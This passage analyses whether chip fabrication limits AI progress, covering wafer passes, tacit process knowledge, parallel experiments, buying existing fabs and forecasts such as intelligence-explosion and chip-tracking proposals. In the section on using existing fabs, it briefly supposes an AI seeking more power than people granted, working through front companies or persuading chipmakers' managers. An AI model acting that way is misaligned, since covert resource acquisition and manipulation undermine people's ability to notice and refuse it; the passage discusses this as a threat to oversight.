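| Six full passes at twice the speed | 240–360 days |
| Two full passes and four short tests | 240–360 days |
| One full pass and two short tests, all at twice the speed | 60–90 days |

Used together, they cut the time by seven eighths. That is an optimistic case, but it doesn't require any new physics.

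Thinking faster helps much less. If human engineers spend 20 days studying the results of each pass, the six passes take 600 to 840 days. An agent that studied each pass's results in one day would save 114 days, or 14 to 19%. To save more, it has to learn more from each pass so that it needs fewer passes.

It is hard to say whether halving the passes is realistic. An algorithm roughly halved the best engineer's costs in Lam Research's etching game, but the game simulated only one step, and most of the difficulty in a full process comes from steps that affect one another. For example, the Samsung engineer describes a change at step 50 that causes defects at step 350.

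The case for moving wafers through the fab faster is stronger, because they spend most of the cycle time waiting. If a wafer travelled alone through 1,000 steps and each took 20 minutes, including transport, it would finish in about 14 days. This is close to the 15 days Rapidus hopes to achieve for urgent lots. Six such runs, one after another, would take 12 weeks.

To get near that pace, the agent would have to keep its fab almost empty, which is expensive. The Samsung engineer puts the cost of a leading-edge fab at $10–25 billion. Spread over five years, a $20 billion fab costs about $11 million a day whether or not it makes anything. An agent in a hurry might be willing to pay that for longer than a commercial chipmaker would.

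Short tests can check memory cells without the wiring above them, or the wiring alone, but they miss faults that depend on the whole process. The finished chips also have to last, and the usual life test runs them hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The agent can prepare the next batch during the test, but it has to wait the full six weeks to learn how the chips hold up.

### The argument that fabs limit AI

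People who expect chipmaking to hold AI back usually rely on something like this argument:

1. Much of the knowledge needed to run a leading-edge process is not in documents.
2. The only way to get that knowledge is to run wafers.
3. Running wafers takes a lot of time and scarce equipment.
4. However intelligent an AI system is, it therefore can't quickly make advanced chips without the companies that already make them.

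The Samsung engineer gives the most detailed version for fabs, which considers an AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer estimates that this AI would raise the growth of leading-edge capacity from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2%. After three years, the world would have only 8 to 11% more capacity than without it. The engineer calls the estimate "ultimately a guess".

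Its baseline comes from SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, which forecast 69% growth in advanced capacity from 2024 to 2028. Demand has risen a lot since then. ASML's plans would raise its yearly output of standard EUV machines by about 69% in two years, without the kind of AI the engineer has in mind. Machine deliveries and total capacity don't grow at the same rate, but suppliers evidently respond to large orders faster than the baseline implies. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's current plans cover about a third of that increase.

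The claim about documents is the best supported, since Intel and TSMC had all the records of their processes and still trained new staff alongside experienced ones. But an AI with access to a working fab's sensor data might find some of what the documents leave out.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that much of the knowledge in organisations in general is tacit, so AI systems will have to learn by trial and error in each industry, and sometimes separately in each company. Their example is the self-driving car, which took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely put thousands of bad cars on the road to see what went wrong.

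Fabs differ in this respect because a bad experiment ruins some wafers but rarely hurts anybody, so an owner who can afford the losses can experiment as much as the equipment allows. The point about separate companies applies better to fabs. TSMC's Phoenix fab did not have to relearn everything its Taiwanese engineers had learned, but CXMT could not compare its wafers with Samsung's.

Somebody first had to gain this knowledge by running wafers, but a newcomer copying the process can learn from those people. TSMC's Arizona fab seems to have matched Taiwan's yields far too quickly for its staff to have learned everything from their own wafers.

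For a new process the claim is mostly true, because nobody has the results yet and simulators cover only known effects. The Samsung engineer adds that many faults appear only in volume production. For example, a fault that affects one wafer in 10,000 has a 0.25% chance of appearing in a 25-wafer lot. In a fab that processes 1,000 wafers a day, it appears about once every ten days. Even the most intelligent agent can't find evidence of this fault in a lot where it did not occur, although a clever engineer might suspect it in advance.

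Running wafers takes time and equipment, but how much time depends partly on what the owner will pay. The six passes can take two years in a busy fab or perhaps three months in an almost empty one. Equipment is the firmer limit at the moment, because an agent must first have scanners before it can leave them idle to shorten the passes.

### What an AI could do differently

An AI might learn more from each wafer. Testing a single change took 784 wafers in the earlier example, but engineers can test seven changes with the same number. They divide the wafers into eight groups of 98 and give each group a different combination of changes, chosen so that each change is present in exactly half the wafers. Every wafer then provides information about all seven changes, whereas seven separate experiments would need 5,488 wafers.

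Human engineers already use such designs. With only eight groups, though, the effect of one change can look the same as an interaction between two others, and such interactions are common in chipmaking. An AI that understood the process better could choose changes that are unlikely to interact, or use other measurements to work out which explanation was right.

Learning more per wafer also gives a less lasting advantage than one might expect. Irwin and Klenow found that memory makers' costs fell by about 20% each time their experience doubled. If an AI learned ten times as much from each wafer, its costs at a given cumulative output would be about 52% below a human company's. That is a large advantage, but the AI would still have to double its cumulative output to cut costs by another 20%.

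Running experiments in parallel can save more time. Suppose engineers face six decisions in a row, each with three options, and use one 25-wafer lot for each option. If they make one decision per pass, they need six passes and 450 wafers. They could instead try every combination of two or more decisions at once:

| Decisions tested together | Passes | Wafers | Time in the fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 450 | 16–24 months |
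| 2 | 3 | 675 | 8–12 months |
| 3 | 2 | 1,350 | 5–8 months |
| 6 | 1 | 18,225 | 3–4 months |

Halving the time takes only 50% more wafers. Running all the experiments in one pass takes nearly a month's output from a 20,000-wafer fab. These figures make parallel experiments look better than they are, because the engineers have to know all the options at the start, and single lots would show only large differences.

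A company could also copy its AI engineers. Intel spent more than 400 person-years training people for one fab, but copies of an AI that had worked at the development fab could be at ten new sites the next day and share what they found. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) contrasts software in this way with robots, which a factory has to build one at a time.

The copies would still need people to do the physical work. Leading-edge fabs already move and process wafers automatically, but technicians maintain and repair the tools. The Samsung engineer doesn't consider this a lasting obstacle, since introductory courses for technicians take only eight to ten weeks and full qualification takes two years. But newly trained technicians have little experience with jobs such as rebuilding vacuum chambers. An AI watching through a camera could give them good advice,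 but they would still need practice.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the big savings came only when owners redesigned the factories around it. A new fab might likewise get the most from AI if its owner designed it differently from existing ones. But the agent would then lose the easiest way to get a process working, which is to copy a fab where it already works.

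### Using a fab that already exists

The fastest way for an agent to get advanced chips is to buy them. TSMC makes chips for anyone with an acceptable design and enough money, and a wafer takes 12 to 17 weeks in its 5 nm process. Designing the chip takes longer, and a new customer would have trouble getting capacity during a shortage. Even so, the agent could have working chips before the paperwork for a new fab was finished.

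It could also buy a struggling chipmaker, with its tools and staff, or pay another to expand. That would avoid part of the queue for equipment. Upgrades can also get more output from scanners that are already running. Nordqvist reported that ASML earned €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrading installed machines in the third quarter of 2026. Only someone who owns such scanners, or can work with their owner, can benefit from upgrades.

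An AI system seeking more power than people had agreed to give it could use the same routes. It might work through an ordinary-looking company, or persuade a chipmaker's managers that helping was in their interest. It would not itself need the engineers' knowledge as long as they kept doing their jobs.

Governments could still interfere, as the United States did with Jinhua. Owners can also refuse to sell, and Taiwan would be unlikely to approve the sale of TSMC to an unknown buyer. So fabs give people some control over an AI that needs chips, but only if people notice what it is doing and are prepared to refuse it.

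### Years of delay or a lasting barrier?

The arguments about unwritten knowledge and slow wafer processing show, at most, that building a fab takes a long time. CXMT started from nothing and became a major DRAM maker with the help of documents, hired engineers and state money, all of which a capable agent might also have. No case suggests that a determined newcomer with access to the tools could never learn to make advanced chips.

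How much the delay matters depends on whether AI needs new fabs to become more capable. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development, by improving its software, by designing better chips and manufacturing methods, or by helping build more fabs. They estimate that training a new model takes about three months. Putting new chip technology into existing fabs and making enough of the chips takes many months, and building new fabs takes years.

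They therefore expect software improvements to come first. They give about a 50% chance that these alone could keep speeding up AI progress if people didn't slow it down, for example through regulation. AI could then become much more capable on existing chips before a single new fab was finished. The Samsung engineer agrees that slow chipmaking doesn't rule this out.

Davidson and colleagues also accept much of the argument from unwritten knowledge. They note that chip researchers pass specialised skills "from master to apprentice" and have to run experiments in the physical world. They conclude that AI will automate this work later than software research, but they don't treat these obstacles as a reason automation should fail.

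They are more optimistic about what happens after robots can build factories. They think it about 80% likely that chip production could then sustain accelerating progress by itself, since doubling the number of robots could double the number of new ones built. This estimate is about growth after the whole supply chain is automated, including ASML's lens suppliers and the makers of very pure chemicals. It gives little idea how long the first fully automated fab would take, because the products in that chain that are hardest to reproduce are the ones only one or two companies in the world can make.

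In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week. Current chipmaking could not keep up. Even a wafer that never waited between steps would take about two weeks to go through 1,000 of them, and a new fab would need tools that are also slow to make. Weekly doubling would therefore need a very different way of making computers. Davidson and MacAskill consider one, manufacturing that places individual atoms, as the last of three phases. In the first phase, AI directs human workers, which is much closer to what a fab could do today.

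AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* treats chips and robot parts as "simply more capital goods", and not especially expensive ones. It calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. A return that high is a good reason to expect enormous demand for robots and chips, and it gives suppliers a strong reason to expand. But customers have already booked nearly all of the capacity ASML is adding for 2027, so a high return doesn't make scanners arrive sooner.

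*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a policy proposal based partly on the difficulty of making chips. In the scenario it recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the summary in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5% of AI chips, and the plan assumes that computing power they can't track will not become feasible for ten years.

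Ten years is roughly twice as long as an ordinary company needs to build a fab with everybody's help. The assumption is reasonable only if the governments also control the equipment. A secret builder could not order scanners from ASML or invite its engineers in to install them, so it would have to do without EUV or develop its own. SMIC made 7 nm chips with older scanners, so a secret fab might produce useful but less efficient chips well before the ten years were up. The fab would also need hundreds of tools, large amounts of electricity and regular deliveries of unusual gases, all of which would be hard to hide.
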